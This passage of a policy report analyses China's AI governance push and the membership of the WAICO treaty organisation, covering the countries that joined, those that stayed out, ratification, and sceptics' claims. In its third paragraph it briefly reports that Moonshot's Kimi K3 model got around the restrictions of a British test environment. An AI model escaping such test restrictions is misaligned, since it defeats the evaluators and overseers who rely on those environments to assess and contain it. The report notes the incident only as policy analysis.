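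Participants in the July 2026 dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought only evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would do so. Others thought recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change the policymakers' position.

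There is evidence for both views. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Graylin found that loss of control was still largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies. Several people there told Graylin that American chip restrictions made safety worse by leaving less computing power for testing. This is plausible, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making that argument.

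Events since July fit the second view better. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British test environment, so the risks no longer came only from foreign models. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. TC260 then published its third framework without waiting for anyone to announce AGI.

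Beijing was still not receptive to American proposals. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI nevertheless saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Amodei had also defended chip export controls and argued that democracies should have a lead in AI, so China could reject his plan while sharing some of the fears behind it.

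Other governments may not push China very hard to be more specific, since they put capacity-building ahead of safety in the UN consultations that Tanner and colleagues describe. Governments can care about safety and still set that priority, because most have no frontier developer to regulate and many need trained officials and computing power now. But they would still be exposed to the virus-making model, because people in every country could download it.

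## How far have governments in the Global South taken it up?

Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The day before the conference opened, 29 governments signed the agreement that founded WAICO, but by early December only China seems to have ratified it.

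These figures differ so much because they count acts that require very different levels of commitment. A government can send an official to a meeting just to find out what is happening, and welcoming the Initiative in a joint statement takes only a sentence. Ratifying a treaty also binds later governments, and changing domestic rules can provoke opposition from companies or voters.

### Joint statements

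The broadest endorsement of the Initiative by name came from Africa. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, China and 53 African countries all agreed to the *Beijing Declaration on Jointly Building an All-Weather China-Africa Community* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). In it, "the African side welcomes" the Initiative and appreciates China's efforts on behalf of developing countries in AI governance.

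That is one sentence in a 30-paragraph text, most of which concerns trade, debt, finance and security. African governments also use the text to support China's position on Taiwan and accept that Xinjiang and Hong Kong are China's internal affairs. A government that came to Beijing for a loan or a railway had little reason to hold up the declaration over a line about AI. The paragraph on AI also welcomes an African declaration on AI, adopted in Rabat that June, and describes the UN as the "main channel" for building international rules, so African governments didn't have to choose the Initiative over their own plans.

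The declaration does contain language close to the Initiative's sharpest phrases, condemning "unilateral coercive measures" and opposing "drawing lines on ideological grounds", but in passages on trade and world politics rather than AI. African governments were evidently willing to sign such language, so its absence from the UN resolution on AI two months earlier may have had more to do with winning over Western states than with African objections.

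Pakistan offered more specific support in May 2026, after its prime minister visited Beijing. TRT World's *Pakistan endorses China's global AI governance initiative during Sharif's Beijing visit* (2026) quotes a passage from the joint statement in which Pakistan called WAICO "a concrete step" towards AI that benefits everyone. The headline suggests that Pakistan endorsed the 2023 text, but the quoted passage is about WAICO. In July, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, signed WAICO's founding agreement.

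Of the 53 African governments that welcomed the Initiative in 2024, only 13 had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026.

### At the United Nations

The UN resolution of July 2024 on AI capacity-building drew support from the most countries. *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* (Minlu Zhang, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that the General Assembly adopted it without a vote and that 143 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

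Co-sponsoring a draft before the Assembly adopts it publicly shows support but doesn't oblige a country to spend money or change a law. The United States was also a co-sponsor, which is a good reason not to count co-sponsors as supporters of the Initiative. It was restricting chip sales to China at the time and did not want to condemn its own policy. It could support the resolution because the text was about helping poorer countries use AI and left out the Initiative's complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures.

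China and Zambia then launched the Group of Friends, an informal UN group on the same subject, in December 2024. Zhang reports that representatives of more than 80 other countries came to the first meeting. They included Egypt, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia and Indonesia, but also the United States, Britain and France.

People can easily mistake attendance for membership when they repeat such figures. Basu describes the group as "comprising eighty countries and UN entities", but eighty may be the number of countries that attended the meeting. Basu also credits the group with tabling the July resolution, though the group grew out of that resolution and was formed five months later.

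Zambia's role is better evidence of support. It agreed to co-chair the group, sent a senior finance ministry official, Emmanuel Pamu, to urge others to back it, and later became a founding member of WAICO.

### What the members of WAICO signed

Joining WAICO requires more of governments because it is a treaty organisation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) summarises the founding agreement. A Council makes the decisions and can set up working groups, and a Secretariat carries out the decisions. Any state can join, and the Council can admit observers, including states that don't want to become members.

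SESEC lists three priorities. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match supply with demand, so that a ministry that wanted harvest-forecasting software, for example, might find a supplier in another member state. The third is to support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024.

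SESEC traces WAICO to two of the Initiative's ideas: respect for national sovereignty, and AI as a public good that should narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai that the organisation was a "natural development" of the Initiative.

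However, Guterres was describing where WAICO came from, and András Hárs (2026) points out in *WAICO emerges* that Guterres did not explicitly endorse it. Hárs, who teaches international law in Budapest, also notes that the founding agreement was still not public two days after the ceremony, although the governments invited to sign had seen it.

A country can join WAICO for the training or the business contacts without having a view on the Initiative's 11 proposals. Its signature is strong evidence that it wants to work with China on AI, but weaker evidence that it agrees with China about how to govern AI.

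### Who joined

SESEC names 37 members. It places Russia in Asia, and the table does the same.

| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
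| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By mid-August a 38th country had joined, The Next Web reported. China counts all 38 as founding members.

The later signings were low-key. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, but Iran and Sudan signed through their ambassadors in Beijing, and Vietnam through a chargé d'affaires, who stands in for an ambassador. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds that the ambassadors of Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed for their governments. An ambassador's signature has the same legal force as a president's, but using an ambassador suggests that these governments didn't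 regard the occasion as a major political event.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population. China itself accounts for much of that population, with about a sixth of the world's people.

Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Malaysia and Kenya have other options, so they matter more to China's claim to speak for the Global South than Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran do. Those four have long been under US sanctions, so they had little American goodwill to lose. Tanner and colleagues note that Brazil and Kenya had taken part in the G7 summit in France as partner countries a month before they signed.

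### Who stayed out

No EU country joined, nor did the United States, Japan, South Korea or Australia. Several large developing countries, including Egypt and Nigeria, are also missing from SESEC's list, although Egypt had attended the first meeting of the Group of Friends.

In Southeast Asia, the Philippines, Thailand and Singapore did not join WAICO. Hárs attributes the Philippines' decision to its dispute with China over the South China Sea. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vietnam and Malaysia also have rival claims there and both joined. Unlike them, the Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States. Hárs finds Thailand's absence a mystery, given its close ties with Beijing.

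India is the most important absentee. It is the world's most populous country and the only one of the five original BRICS members not to join. Hárs suggests two reasons. Pakistan is a member and relied heavily on Chinese weapons in its last armed clash with India. India also tends to look to EU rules as a model for its own.

Neither reason seems sufficient. India already belongs to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up and Pakistan also joined, so it can tolerate both countries in an institution it finds useful. Serbia signed the WAICO agreement even though it is a candidate for EU membership and will have to adopt EU law if it gets in.

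India also has alternatives. It hosted its own global AI summit in February 2026, and Eco-Business's *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* lists it as a member of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping. India wants to lead the Global South on AI itself, which gives it a reason not to join a Chinese organisation with the same aim.

Staying out of WAICO also carries a risk. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, warns that India could become isolated while other BRICS countries work on AI rules without it. The risk looks modest for now, since WAICO hasn't made any rules and India could join later.

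### Kazakhstan joins both sides

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It sent Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister and the minister for AI, to the ceremony. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution, Xinhua reported.

Although the Shanghai speech suggested firm support for China's approach, Kazakhstan had just joined a group whose organisers want the world to run on American AI. It probably wants chips and investment from the United States, training and cheap models from China, and good relations with both.

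Kazakhstan can belong to both only while both powers allow it. The American draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" was aimed at this kind of double membership, and if Washington enforced such a rule, Kazakhstan would have to choose between the two. Until then, its signature is weak evidence of which set of principles it prefers.

### Ratification

Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join. Ratification is the later step, often after a vote in parliament, by which the country accepts the treaty as binding.

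China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement, in a legislative vote on 6 November 2026, and was still preparing the organisation for full operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Mchunu's blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the proposal had received a positive response internationally and presented China's vote as a sign of its commitment.

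There seem to be no reports of a second ratification as of early December. It is too soon to read much into that, since less than five months have passed and parliaments often take a year or more to approve treaties. In Brazil, for example, Congress has to approve them. The pace over the next year will be more informative, especially in countries where the legislature can reject the treaty.

### How well have the sceptics' claims held up?

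In 2024, 53 African countries welcomed the Initiative by name, so Basu's claim in an essay of 21 May 2026 that developing countries had "not explicitly endorsed" China's diplomatic push on AI was too strong. Basu also wrote that they had not backed the institutions China had proposed. Pakistan backed WAICO five days later, and the July signatures made that claim entirely out of date.

Basu's broader prediction has proved more accurate. He expected developing countries to use Chinese products selectively, work with several powers at once and avoid "wholesale, normative alignment" with China. Kazakhstan has done almost exactly that, and Brazil and Kenya have also maintained ties with the G7.

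Speakers at the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were also sceptical. They described WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had few high-level signatories, mostly from large emerging economies, with no Western participants and few African ones.

The speakers were wrong about Africa. Ten of the 29 founders are African, about a third, and three more African countries signed the following week. The members are not mainly large economies either, since they include Laos, Lesotho, Tajikistan and Nicaragua. The speakers may have meant that few African countries joined relative to the size of the continent, which would be a fairer claim. Hárs calls ten out of 55 "surprisingly low" given China's perceived influence there.

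Critics had a stronger case about the signatories' rank. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named no head of state or government among the signatories.

The remark about optics is harder to dismiss, because whether it's right depends on what WAICO does. Veronika Blablová told CEIAS in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work. A council and a secretariat can meet and publish plans without a budget, but they can't pay for many data centres or teachers.

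### What members hope to get

China's clearest promise is still Xi's offer of 5,000 training places over five years, though The Next Web notes that the figure comes from state media and that nobody has confirmed it independently.

If China keeps the promise and gives every place to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to a ministry in Lesotho but almost none to Indonesia's government. China can do more when it wants to. According to TRT World, it has trained 1,000 Pakistani agricultural technicians under a separate programme.

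Blablová says Xi also promised regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Several centres already exist, including one with Laos and one for the BRICS countries. Speakers in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested that China had built more capacity abroad through its companies' open models than through diplomatic commitments. But countries can download those models without joining WAICO.

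Members therefore seem to be hoping for future access. When Pakistan signed, it stressed the need to bridge the AI divide, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). A government could want technology and training for that reason while disagreeing with China about censorship or the role of the state.

Hárs thinks that Ethiopia and Kenya owed China so much for infrastructure that they "had little choice" but to sign. Debt may well have made it awkward to refuse. But Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, isn't on SESEC's list, so heavy debt evidently isn't enough to make a country sign.

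Some governments may also like China's emphasis on state control. Basu observes that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as to Iran and Russia. Yet Indonesia joined WAICO and India did not, which suggests that a government's use of such controls does not reliably predict whether it will join.

### Has anyone changed policy?

Governments in the Global South have so far shown little sign of rewriting their AI rules because of the Initiative. The closest thing to a commitment is the 2024 China-Africa declaration, in which both sides agreed to curb abuses of AI through measures such as a "national code of conduct". Under that wording, each country can decide what its code contains.

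Even if a member adopted rules that resembled China's, it would be hard to prove where they came from, because a government that wants to silence critics could think of such controls on its own. Basu attributes the spread of online content controls mainly to domestic politics and doesn't think governments are blindly copying China.

Blablová suggests that Chinese norms and standards could instead spread through technology, as countries build Chinese models and infrastructure into their own systems. WAICO could speed this up by harmonising technical standards, which RCC lists among its functions. For example, a health ministry that built its records system around a Chinese model would have a practical reason to prefer Chinese standards the next time it bought software, whatever it thought of the Initiative.

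Two scholars in China disagree about how much influence AI cooperation could give the country. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University told Eco-Business that it could become a new phase of the Belt and Road, making members more dependent on Chinese technology and giving Chinese firms a "first-mover advantage". Xue Lan of Tsinghua University called the idea that China would use technical assistance to impose its values "a really far-fetched fantasy", and said China would welcome American help with the training.

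In Hao's argument, a country could become dependent on China without China imposing anything, through a series of sensible purchases that each saved it money. Hao also thinks Southeast Asian countries could benefit from the competition between China and the United States, as long as they don't have to rely on one of them alone. Avoiding that reliance would be easier for Indonesia, which many suppliers want as a customer, than for Laos.
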